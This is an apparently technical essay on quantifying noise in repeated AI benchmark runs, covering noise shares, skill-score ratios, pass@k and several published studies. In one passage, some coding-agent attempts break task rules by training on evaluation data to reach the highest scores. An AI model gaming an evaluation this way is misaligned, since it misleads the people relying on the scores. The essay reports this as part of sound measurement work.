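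The noise share is also a ratio of two rates at which results differ. Two runs on the same item give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), while two runs on items drawn independently at random give different results with probability 2P(1 − P). The noise share is the first probability, averaged over items, divided by the second. If results differ 18 percent of the time for runs on the same item and 50 percent of the time for runs on random items, the noise share is 0.36.

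This makes 1 − SSS a form of Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. Stanford AIMS Lab uses kappa to measure agreement between human or AI judges who label the same answers. If two runs replace the two judges, their kappa on a large suite is 1 − SSS.

Under squared error, the identity holds for any numerical score, including partial credit, although *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* lists partial credit as a case that would need a new formulation. The evaluator replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of an item's scores across runs and P(1 − P) with the variance of all scores in the suite. The formula is undefined when a model passes everything or fails everything, because it divides by the baseline's entropy, which is then zero.

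### The share in bits

The logarithmic score turns the noise share into a statement about information. Let H(p) be the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), in bits. Then

SSS = mean of H(p) / H(P),

and 1 − SSS is the share of the baseline's uncertainty that knowing the item removes. The amount removed, H(P) − mean of H(p), is known in information theory as the mutual information between the item and the result.

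A model might pass half of a suite's items 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. These are the good rain forecaster's probabilities, so the noise share is again 0.36 under the Brier score and 0.47 under the logarithmic score.

The relative gap between the two rules grows as the model becomes more consistent. With pass rates of 99 and 1 percent, the noise share would be about 4 percent under the Brier score and 8 percent under the logarithmic score. An evaluator who worries about rare failures may therefore prefer the logarithmic score, although pass rates so close to 0 or 1 take many runs to estimate.

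### Other denominators for the same noise

Two other measures of AI behaviour start from the same quantity, the mean of p(1 − p), and divide it by something else.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two suites. They define outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)². Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), their measure is one minus the ratio of the average item entropy, where each item's entropy is p(1 − p), to the entropy of a fair coin, 0.25. This denominator is the same for every suite and model.

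In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They split a model's error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance around that average. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". For pass/fail results under squared error, an item with pass rate p has a total error of 1 − p, made up of a bias part, (1 − p)², and a variance part, p(1 − p). Over a suite with mean pass rate P, error-incoherence is the mean of p(1 − p) divided by 1 − P, which equals the noise share multiplied by P.

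In each of the three suites below, item entropy is 0.09 and two runs on the same item disagree 18 percent of the time.

| Pass rates | Noise share | Noise relative to a fair coin | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| All at 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The fair-coin version, or the disagreement rate itself, is the right measure if the only question is whether the model will do the same thing again. The noise share is the right one for finding out which problems the model can solve. Error-incoherence applies only to failures. Nearly all failures are inconsistent behaviour when every item passes 90 percent of the time, but most are systematic when every item fails 90 percent of the time.

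Confusing these measures can reverse a conclusion. On the hardest GAIA level, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* describes as a gain in consistency. But the paper's variances imply that two runs on the same item disagreed about 9 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 19 percent of the time for GPT-5. GPT-4o was more repeatable, largely because it nearly always failed. GPT-5 had the higher intraclass correlation because its pass rates differed far more from item to item.

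*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes a further problem with the logarithmic version of error-incoherence. If each answer enters the calculation as a forecast that puts all its probability on one option, the geometric mean of those forecasts puts almost all its probability on the most common answer. When that answer is correct, the bias term vanishes and all of the error counts as variance. A model that errs in one sample out of nine and a model that errs in four out of nine then both get an incoherence of about 1, whereas the squared-error version for pass/fail results gives 0.89 and 0.56. The noise share in bits avoids the problem because the evaluator pools the runs into a single pass rate before taking logarithms.

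### A suite of coin flips has a ratio of one

The RSS does not measure how much signal an evaluation contains. In the earlier coin-flip suite, where every item has an 83 percent pass rate, the noise share is 1. The repeated runs give a forecast of 83 percent for each item, and later runs pass 83 percent of the time. Recalibration therefore changes nothing, so the two self-skill scores are equal and the RSS is exactly 1.

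In the contrasting suite, the model always passes 83 items and always fails the other 17, so the noise share is 0. The RSS is then zero divided by zero, which makes it undefined for a perfectly repeatable suite.

The noise share measures how much signal there is, and the RSS shows whether the repeated runs anticipate it correctly. If the RSS is below one, the runs make the model's successes and failures look more certain than they are. If it is above one, they look less certain than they are.

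If the outcome is another run under the same conditions and the pass rates are exact, the ratio equals one whenever it is defined. Estimates from a few runs will differ from one only because of sampling error. The ratio becomes informative when the outcome comes from different conditions, such as a different prompt or real use.

The table below again uses the suite with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and varies only the outcome. The forecasts always come from single runs with the original prompt.

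| Outcome | True rates | Noise share after recalibration, Brier | RSS, Brier | RSS, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh run, same prompt | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Run with a new prompt | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Majority vote of three runs | 0.972 and 0.028 | 0.11 | 3.31 | 2.55 |
| At least one pass in three runs | 0.999 and 0.271 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

The old pass rates are badly overconfident as forecasts for the new prompt. Their expected Brier score is 0.25, no better than predicting 50 percent for every item, although recalibrating them would lower it to 0.21. The average score would not reveal this, because the model still passes half of its attempts. Rabanser and colleagues measure prompt robustness by rewording each task five times and dividing the accuracy on the reworded tasks by the original accuracy, capped at one. This model would get a perfect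 1 on their measure even though its RSS fell to 0.43.

A high RSS need not mean that the model is at fault, as the majority vote shows. An item with a 90 percent pass rate passes a majority vote of three runs with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 0.972. Voting cancels some of the noise, so its outcome is much more predictable than that of a single run. An evaluator who forecast 97.2 percent for the vote would get an RSS of one again.

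In the last row, the model counts as successful if any of three attempts passes, and the two scoring rules give ratios on opposite sides of one. The extra attempts make the easier items almost certain to succeed, which the logarithmic score rewards heavily, but they make the harder items less predictable. Bröcker and Bach expect an unusual ratio to be "a fundamental statistical property" of a forecasting system, which different scoring rules should detect given enough data. Here the probabilities are exact, so more data would not resolve the disagreement. An evaluator should choose the scoring rule before seeing the results, and should not draw strong conclusions from a ratio only slightly above one.

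### Deciding what counts as a run

The evaluator also chooses what may vary between the runs that make up the forecast. Rabanser and colleagues kept the prompt fixed for their consistency runs and set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so the remaining differences came from sources such as rounding and server load. Hägele and colleagues drew 30 samples per multiple-choice question, three for each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance they measured includes the effect of changing those examples.

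In the suite above, an evaluator could choose the old or the new prompt at random for each run. The pass rates would then average 0.8 and 0.2, and the noise share would be 0.64. This is higher than the 0.36 from the original prompt alone because the forecast now accounts for prompt sensitivity. For a later run that also used a randomly chosen prompt, the RSS would be one. Both noise shares are correct, but a published noise share is hard to interpret without a list of what changed between runs.

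Evaluations also differ in how they score unfinished attempts. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave a coding agent scientific tasks with a time limit, and runs that did not submit an answer in time received no score. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* counts timeouts as wrong answers. If a model finishes half of its attempts at an item and always passes when it finishes, the first rule gives a pass rate of 1 and an entropy of zero, while the second gives a pass rate of 0.5 and the highest entropy possible for two outcomes. Treating "unfinished" as a third outcome keeps timeouts separate from wrong answers, and proper scoring rules can handle three categories as easily as two.

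The outcome can also be the specific answer the model gives. Suppose a model never answers a multiple-choice question correctly but picks each of the three wrong options a third of the time. Its pass/fail entropy is zero because it always fails. Under the Brier score for several categories, which adds up the squared errors over the options, the entropy of its answers is 1 − 3 × (1/3)², or about 0.67. A model that always picked the same wrong option would have an entropy of zero by both measures, and that repeated choice might suggest a fixed misconception or an error in the answer key.

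*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) measures the spread of repeated responses in a similar way, using entropy scaled from 0 to 1. It reports the share of correct responses separately, since a model can be consistently wrong. For answers, the item's own entropy is probably more useful than a noise share, because the noise share's baseline would be the overall frequency of A, B, C and D across the suite. That frequency depends mostly on where the test's designers put the correct answers.

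### Separating item difficulty from capability

So far the signal has been the difference between items that a model usually passes and items that it usually fails. But most people who read benchmark scores want to compare models, and variation between items can make that harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a model's results into the same two parts as the intraclass correlation, but calls the part between items "data noise" because it comes from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same split to calculate the standard error of a benchmark score.

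The two views can give very different estimates of noise. In one of Wang's examples, model A correctly answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions and model B answers 52, and each is right on its own random selection of the questions. Each model gives the same answers every time, so both have a noise share of zero. But if a model has a 50 percent chance of knowing each sampled question, its score has a standard deviation of 5 correct answers out of 100, so a lead of 2 is no evidence that B would do better on other questions.

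To find the capability signal, an evaluator needs several models that each attempt every item several times. Let p now be one model's pass rate on one item, and let q be that item's pass rate averaged over all of the models. The evaluator then has three forecasts for a result. P uses no information, q uses the item, and p uses both the item and the model. Under the Brier score,

item difficulty signal = P(1 − P) − mean of q(1 − q)

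capability signal = mean of q(1 − q) − mean of p(1 − p)

noise = mean of p(1 − p).

The three parts add up to the baseline entropy. The capability signal is what knowing the model adds once the item is known. It equals the variance of pass rates between models on the same item, averaged over items. Replacing each product with H gives the same split in bits.

Stanford AIMS Lab further divides the capability signal into the difference between the models' average scores and the interaction between models and items. The interaction is how unusually well or badly a model does on particular items, given its overall level. The table below shows three suites, each with two models, A and B, and two equal-sized groups of items. The shares are fractions of the baseline entropy of 0.25.

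| A's pass rates | B's pass rates | Item difficulty | Model average | Interaction | Noise | Intraclass correlation of each model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

In the first suite, each model has a fairly high intraclass correlation, but the suite cannot tell the models apart because they do not differ. The second suite separates the models very well, even though each model's results look like coin flips when examined alone. An evaluator who dropped suites with low intraclass correlations would discard the second suite. This is a serious limitation of treating items as cases for a single model, and it is the main reason to collect repeated runs from several models.

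The third suite has plenty of capability signal, yet both models score 50 percent. Whether the interaction is useful depends on the decision. A company could use it to send each kind of task to the model that does it best. In a general ranking the models would tie, and Stanford AIMS Lab accordingly counts only the model averages as signal in its reliability coefficient. The interaction can also include effects other than capability, such as one model having memorised a question.

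Estimating the interaction between model and item requires repeated runs, because in a single run a model's particular weakness on an item looks the same as bad luck. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* collects several responses for every pair of model and item. It treats them as independent draws under a fixed prompt, sampling setup and scoring rule, which gives p a clear meaning.

When two models attempt the same items, subtracting one model's results from the other's cancels the item difficulty they share, leaving the gap between the averages, the interaction and the run-to-run noise. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a suite of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of models near 50 percent accuracy needs a difference of about 11 points to reach statistical significance at the 5 percent level. Comparing the models item by item and averaging over repeated runs reduces that to between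 2 and 4 points.

### Models as cases

An evaluator who cares only about total scores can treat each model as a case. The forecast is the distribution of a model's total scores over repeated runs, the outcome is its total score on another run, and the baseline is the distribution of total scores across all models. A low noise share means knowing which model took the test makes its score much easier to predict.

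Suppose every model's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If the models' average scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the noise share under squared error is 1.5² / (1.5² + 15²), or about 0.01. If the averages have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the noise share is 1.5² / (1.5² + 1²), or about 0.69. The items, the grading and the run-to-run variation are the same in both cases.

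The next table adds two intermediate cases and the noise share under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The averages and the run-to-run errors are both assumed to be normally distributed. The last column gives the chance of ranking two randomly chosen models in the wrong order after running each once.

| Standard deviation of model averages | Noise share, squared error | Noise share, CRPS | Chance of a wrong order |
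|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3% |
| 5 points | 0.08 | 0.29 | 9% |
| 1.5 points | 0.50 | 0.71 | 25% |
| 1 point | 0.69 | 0.83 | 31% |

Each noise share under the CRPS is the square root of the one under squared error, as with the RSS for normal distributions. The same models on the same suite can therefore have a noise share of 10% under the CRPS and 1% under squared error. The chance of ranking models in the wrong order doesn't depend on the scoring rule, so it is easier to interpret for anyone choosing between models.

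The amount of signal in a suite therefore depends on which models the evaluator compares. A leaderboard that includes small, old models will make almost any suite look precise, but a buyer choosing among the top three needs the noise share for models close to those three. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies the sources of variance in rankings of more than 4,000 models, and results from such a wide pool may reveal little about how well a suite separates models of similar ability.

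The same problem arises when the cases are different setups of one model. Wiedmann and colleagues tested 432 agent configurations on each of four scientific tasks, with five runs per configuration, and varied features such as the instructions, the time limit and the size of the underlying model. Pooling tasks in such a design can hide the noise. Suppose configurations average 20 points on one task and 80 on another. Within each task, the configurations' averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, and repeated runs of the same configuration have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The noise share under squared error is 0.69 within either task but only 0.002 when the two are pooled. Nearly all of the pooled signal is the difference between the tasks, which doesn't help anyone choose a configuration.

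When each case is a model, the RSS can test whether scores carry over to another setting. *Signal and Noise* (2025) studies a related question for developers who train small models to decide how to build large ones. Across 465 models and 30 benchmarks, it found that a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio was highly correlated with the chance that a ranking of small models would hold at a larger scale. The outcome there is the ranking of the large models, which can differ from the small-model results for reasons that repeated runs would not reveal.

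New test items have a similar effect. In one example, models' average scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, again with 1.5 points between runs. If replacing the items changes each model's expected score by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 3 points, the noise share of the outcome under squared error is 0.31. Repeated runs on the old items gave a noise share of 0.08, so the RSS is about 0.27. More runs on the old items would estimate those models' scores more precisely, but the ratio would stay at 0.27 because none of those runs includes the variation from changing the items.

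## How much do results vary when an evaluation is repeated?

The suites in the worked examples had exact pass rates. On a real suite, an evaluator has to estimate them from repeated runs, but most papers on AI agents report only one run per item. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much results vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a suite of 500 reported problems in real software projects. An agent edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether it has fixed the problem.

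The researchers used three models that anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding) and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold the team built, and R2E-Gym is the scaffold used to train DeepSWE-preview. They tested each pairing at two temperature settings, which made 12 configurations. Running each configuration ten times on all 500 items produced 60,000 trajectories, which are complete records of the agent's text, actions and tool results.

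Within each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This range tends to grow with the number of runs, but the standard deviation doesn't. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two runs of the same agent would differ by about 1.7 points on average, so a rise from 31 to 33 percent after one run of each version is very weak evidence that the new version is better.

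When the difference between two scores is larger, the choice of runs does not change which score is higher. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5 percent in nano-agent and 34.9 percent in R2E-Gym at its usual temperature, and no choice of runs could reverse that order.

### Why temperature zero is not deterministic

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and normally picks one at random. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Yet the standard deviations at temperature zero were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and they were at least as high as at the usual temperature in all six combinations of model and scaffold.

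Rounding is one cause of variation between runs. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the answer. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 equals 100, because each 0.4 disappears in the rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) equals 101. A model's probabilities come from very long sums that the hardware splits into parallel parts, and the order of addition can depend on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can decide which token the model writes when two are almost equally probable. An agent's tools can also add variation, for example through timing.

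One changed token can change the result, because each token a model writes depends on the text before it. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a web framework, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens in two runs at temperature zero. In one run, the model then wrote that it would search for a particular class. It searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other run, it wrote that it would check the source code, then searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

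Setting the temperature to zero mostly delays the point at which repeated runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first difference moved from token 5 to token 56, and for Qwen3-32B it moved from token 9 to token 32. Even the later positions are very early in trajectories of many thousands of tokens.

The rise in variation at temperature zero may be due to chance. The largest relative change was for Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, where the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. The variance ratio is about 2.9, but with ten runs at each setting it would have to be about 4 to pass a conventional significance test.

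Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the evaluation measures. DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent, while Devstral-2's barely changed. An evaluator who turns off random sampling to get a steadier score may instead measure a weaker system without making the score any steadier.

### Noise shares from real runs

The spread of the total scores gives a first estimate of the noise share. If chance acts separately on each of N items, the variance of a run's score is the mean of p(1 − p) divided by N. Therefore

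noise share ≈ N × (standard deviation of run scores)² / P(1 − P).

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym averaged 34.4 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its estimate is 500 × 0.015² / (0.344 × 0.656), or 0.50. The estimate for Devstral-2 in nano-agent is 0.26. Across all 12 configurations, the estimates range from 0.18 to 0.94 and average 0.49.

Most of that spread is probably sampling error. A variance estimated from ten runs has a standard error of about 47 percent of its value, so the 95 percent interval around 0.26 runs from 0.12 to 0.87, and the one around 0.50 runs from 0.24 to beyond the maximum of 1. If every configuration had a true noise share of 0.49, sampling error alone would give the 12 estimates a standard deviation of about 0.23, close to the actual 0.22.

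Repeated attempts at the same item are more informative. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Both equal the ordinary pass rate when k is 1. With two attempts,

pass@2 − pass@1 = mean of [1 − (1 − p)²] − mean of p = mean of p(1 − p).

The gap between pass@2 and pass@1 equals the gap between pass@1 and pass^2. Pass@1 and pass@2 are enough to calculate the noise share under the Brier score. In the earlier suite with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, pass@1 is 50 percent and pass@2 is 59 percent. Dividing the difference of 0.09 by 0.25, which is pass@1 × (1 − pass@1), gives the same noise share as before, 0.36.

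Bjarnason and colleagues quote the share of items solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and the share solved in all five (pass^5). These were 52.9 and 15.5 percent for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, and 76.2 and 49.1 percent for Devstral-2 in nano-agent. Turning these into noise shares requires an assumption about how pass rates vary across items. A common choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which has mean a/(a + b) and noise share (a + b)/(a + b + 1). The table shows the results of fitting the mean to pass@1, the average single-attempt pass rate, and then fitting either pass@5 or pass^5.

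| Configuration | Average score | Noise share from run totals | Noise share from five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 0.26 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym, temperature zero | 35.4% | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The last row uses only pass@5. Under the logarithmic score, the fits in the first two rows imply noise shares of about 0.45 and 0.32.

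The five-attempt results also rule out the highest noise share estimated from run totals, 0.94 for Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. If the share were that high, nearly every item would have a pass rate close to the average of 22 percent, and five attempts would solve about 67 percent of items, about 45 points more than one attempt. The largest gain in any configuration was 24.9 points.

The total number of items solved can stay fairly steady even when the noise share is 0.4. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, that share means about 90 of the 500 items give different results in two runs, but the number solved changes by only about eight on average because most gains and losses cancel.

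Noise shares on GAIA, another agent suite, range from below these values to above them. On its hardest level, the intraclass correlations from *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* correspond to noise shares of 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for GPT-5.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang explains that the spread of a few totals is a poor estimator because five runs provide only five totals, whereas the item results provide a separate measure of inconsistency for every item. In a simulation with five runs of 100 fair coin flips, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from item results. Fair coins are a favourable case, but with pass rates of 0.9 the same calculation still gives a large advantage, about 33 times, and the evaluator needs no extra data.

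Item-level estimates need a correction when there are few runs. If a model passes three of five attempts, inserting 0.6 into p(1 − p) underestimates the entropy on average, because the pass rate is estimated from the same attempts. Multiplying by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, removes the bias. Adding more items would not remove it, because the same bias affects each one. On MATH500, a suite of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that uncorrected estimates of one component, based on five answers per question, were still off by about 70 percent with 2,000 resampled questions.

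Wang measures both data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from differences between a model's answers to the same question. Their sum is total noise. For a single model, the noise share is prediction noise divided by total noise. Running the same questions more times averages away prediction noise but not data noise.

To measure how large each part is in comparisons, Wang took more than 100,000 pairs of models and subtracted one model's results from the other's, item by item. If two models with the same pass rate P succeeded independently, the variance of the difference would be 2P(1 − P). On most suites it was close to P(1 − P), whichever models were paired, because shared item difficulty cancelled about half the variance.

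A simple model explains this regularity. If pass rates follow a beta distribution with parameters P and 1 − P, and two similar models have the same pass rate on each item, the noise share is one half whatever the average score, because the parameters add up to 1. The average of 0.49 from the run totals above almost exactly matches this, but the five-attempt figures for Devstral-2 in nano-agent are clearly lower. Wang also found that stronger models tend to have more items with pass rates near 0 or 1, which would push their noise shares below one half.

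In most comparisons between models, prediction noise was larger than data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise, so in the earlier split of signal and noise, the interaction between models and items is less than an eighth of the noise. Similar models mostly do badly on the same questions, and any strengths particular to one model are hard to see in a single run.

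Repeating an evaluation can reduce the larger source of error when comparing two versions of a model. Wang gives an example of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, or saved version of a model, and were tested on SWE-bench Verified at intervals. With one answer per question, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

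Changing the sampling temperature can shift uncertainty between prediction noise and data noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but total noise was about the same. At the lower temperature, the models gave the same answers more consistently, but a lead was no more likely to hold on new questions. A low share of prediction noise can therefore result from the temperature setting and doesn't necessarily mean the test is better.

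Wang found exceptions to these patterns, including multiple-choice suites on which models score close to random guessing. All of the data came from tests with correct answers, so the same proportions may not hold for evaluations of style or safety.

### Steady totals on large suites

*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of six Arabic-centred language models, seems to be a counterexample to this instability. The developers ran each model three times on each Arabic benchmark, changing only the random seed, and almost 90 percent of the results had a standard deviation below one point.

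The table shows the results of the formula for run totals for five of these suites, averaged over the models. The item counts predate an audit that removed flawed questions, which were about 5 percent of the items in the suites it covered.

| Suite | Items | Average standard deviation | Average noise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU, school and university exams | 14,455 | 0.17 points | 0.43 |
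| AraSTEM, science and mathematics | 10,824 | 0.12 points | 0.23 |
| IFEval-Ar, following instructions | 404 | 0.91 points | 0.25 |
| AraDiCE-Culture, cultural knowledge | 180 | 1.28 points | 0.26 |
| AA-LCR-Ar, questions on long documents | 100 | 3.13 points | 0.49 |

Each noise share has a standard error of at least 40 percent of its value, so the suites can't be ranked reliably by noise share. But the standard deviations differ by a factof of 26, while the noise shares differ only by a factor of about two. ArabicMMLU's total is steady mainly because it averages over so many questions. The models may be nearly as inconsistent on its individual questions as on those in AA-LCR-Ar, whose totals vary by several points.

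*Jais 3* notes that its most variable benchmarks tend to be small. Agent evaluations also often have few items, because each one takes long to run. Their totals will therefore look less stable than those of large question banks, even when the noise shares are equal.

### One task, 52 times

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated one task many times, whereas the studies above all spread their runs over many items. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. The score was the program's AUC on a million flights that the agents never saw. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one.

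In the main experiment, three agents each worked with two models, and each of the six pairings made 52 attempts. Among attempts that followed the rules, the median standard deviation of scores within a pairing was 0.0107. The average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. If each pairing is treated as a case, these figures imply a noise share of about 0.9 under squared error, so knowing which agent and model wrote a program removes only about a tenth of the variance in its score. When the researchers compared two agents on the same model by averaging three attempts from each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of all possible draws.

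Grading contributed very little of this noise, unlike in *Accelerate Bench*. The standard error from the finite set of flights was about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002.

Other conclusions from the same attempts are clear. Every rule-following attempt improved on the original program, whose AUC was 0.7148, and in a follow-up with a larger model the average improvement was 2.7 standard deviations. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also compared that larger model with a smaller one from the same family. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, a difference of 7.1 standard errors, but comparing one attempt with each would have favoured the smaller model 28 percent of the time.

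Cheating also caused some of the variation. Ten of the 312 attempts broke the task's rules about data, five by training on a file meant only for evaluation and five by computing features from the batch of flights they had to score. These ten included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Removing all ten lowered the median standard deviation by a fifth, from 0.0133 to 0.0107. An evaluator who looked only at the spread of scores would have attributed that difference to chance.

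Scores vary similarly on longer tasks graded with partial credit. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate business software through a web browser, with points for each part of a task. For four models, the best of three attempts scored roughly 8 points higher than a single attempt.

A similar shortcut to pass@2 works for scores like these. Taking the better of two attempts raises the average score by half the average gap between two attempts, which is the entropy under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Each further attempt adds less than the one before, so taking the best of two gives at least half the gain of taking the best of three. The average entropy per task in *SaaS-Bench* is therefore between 4 and 8 points on a 100-point scale.

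### Less consistent errors after longer reasoning

Inconsistency varies across items. Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, their term for the share of a model's error that comes from variance, in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models from the Qwen3 family. The tests included GPQA, a set of hard science questions, along with coding problems from SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. On all of these tests, error-incoherence was higher for groups of questions on which the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

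Reasoning also tends to be longer on harder questions, as the paper acknowledges. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split each question's answers at their median length. The longer answers were more incoherent than the shorter ones, even though the two groups had similar accuracy. For pass/fail results at equal accuracy, higher error-incoherence also means a higher noise share.

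That does not show that thinking longer makes a model less consistent, because a model may write more when it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Model size had no uniform effect either. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, but less consistent errors on the hardest group, though the latter trend was noisy.

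Hägele and colleagues predicted from these results that advanced AI systems will fail more often through something like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that Hägele and colleagues move between their technical definition of incoherence and the everyday meaning of the word. He also argued that their conclusions about future alignment would not follow from the experiments even if the results had gone the other way. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* also argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the conclusion. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but says that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

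One critic described a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why the fact that nearly all of its error is variance should reassure anyone that it will not pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that such a model seems to be in a much better position. He also expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

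The measurements support the conclusion that a suite's average noise share may be too low for the items on which models reason longest. This is a narrower claim than the forecast about advanced AI, which is what the critics mainly object to. They are right that noise's share of error doesn't measure how much harm the errors would do, and the tests were mostly questions with known answers, not situations in which a model could pursue a goal.

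### Repeated safety tests

Safety tests have the same problem, but a rare failure may matter more than the average. Hägele and colleagues asked questions about advanced AI risks in two forms. In the multiple-choice version, error-incoherence again rose with reasoning length. The open-ended version had no single correct answer, so they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how widely the replies were scattered. The scatter also grew with reasoning length. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected.

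Two replies can be far apart in this measure because their wording differs, yet both be harmless. A safety evaluator would also need to classify each reply, for instance as a refusal or as compliance with a dangerous request, before calculating a noise share.

Scores on the repeated safety tests in *Jais 3* varied much less. On AraSafe, the six models' average scores were between 92 and 93 percent, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.63 points over three runs. On the general part of a second test, the averages were between 98.9 and 100 percent, and two models scored 100 percent in every run.

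When scores are this close to the maximum, the total can't vary much between runs. Suppose a model responds safely to 99 percent of 1,000 prompts. If it always fails on the same ten, the noise share is 0 and the standard deviation of the total is zero. If it instead has a 1 percent chance of failing on each of the 1,000 prompts, the noise share is 1, but the standard deviation is still only about 0.3 percentage points.

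A developer could study the ten prompts the first model fails on and try to fix those failures, but any prompt could eventually make the second model fail if users sent it often enough. Three runs would seldom reveal this for a given prompt, because a prompt with a 1 percent failure rate passes all three 97 percent of the time. Across the whole suite, however, three runs are enough to tell the two models apart. The first fails on the same ten prompts each time, while the second fails on about 30 prompts in all, with hardly any repeats.

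## How many runs and items does the ratio need?

To estimate the noise share of a real suite, a team has to estimate each item's pass rate from K runs, and a small K makes the model look more predictable than it is. With one run per item, the estimated noise share is always zero.

More runs shrink this error at a known rate. If an item passes c of its K runs, the obvious step is to put c/K in place of p in p(1 − p), which statisticians call a plug-in estimate. The square of c/K averages p² + p(1 − p)/K, so the plug-in estimate averages

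p − p² − p(1 − p)/K = p(1 − p) × (K − 1)/K.

Too few runs per item make the measured noise share too low. A suite with a true share of 0.36 would show about 0.18 with two runs, 0.29 with five and 0.35 with 25. An evaluator can avoid this bias by counting the pairs of runs on each item that disagree. Half the share of disagreeing pairs is c(K − c)/(K(K − 1)), which averages exactly p(1 − p) even with only two runs.

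### Five runs can look like overconfidence

A small K distorts the ratio of skill scores (RSS) more, because it lowers the numerator and raises the denominator. Suppose the outcome is one more run under the same conditions, so the true RSS is 1, and the intraclass correlation Q (one minus the noise share) is 0.5.

With five runs, the plug-in noise share of the issued forecast is 0.5 × 4/5, or 0.40. The recalibrated forecast has to allow for luck in those five runs, so it pulls each pass rate towards the suite average P:

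recalibrated forecast = P + w × (c/K − P), where w = KQ / (1 + (K − 1)Q).

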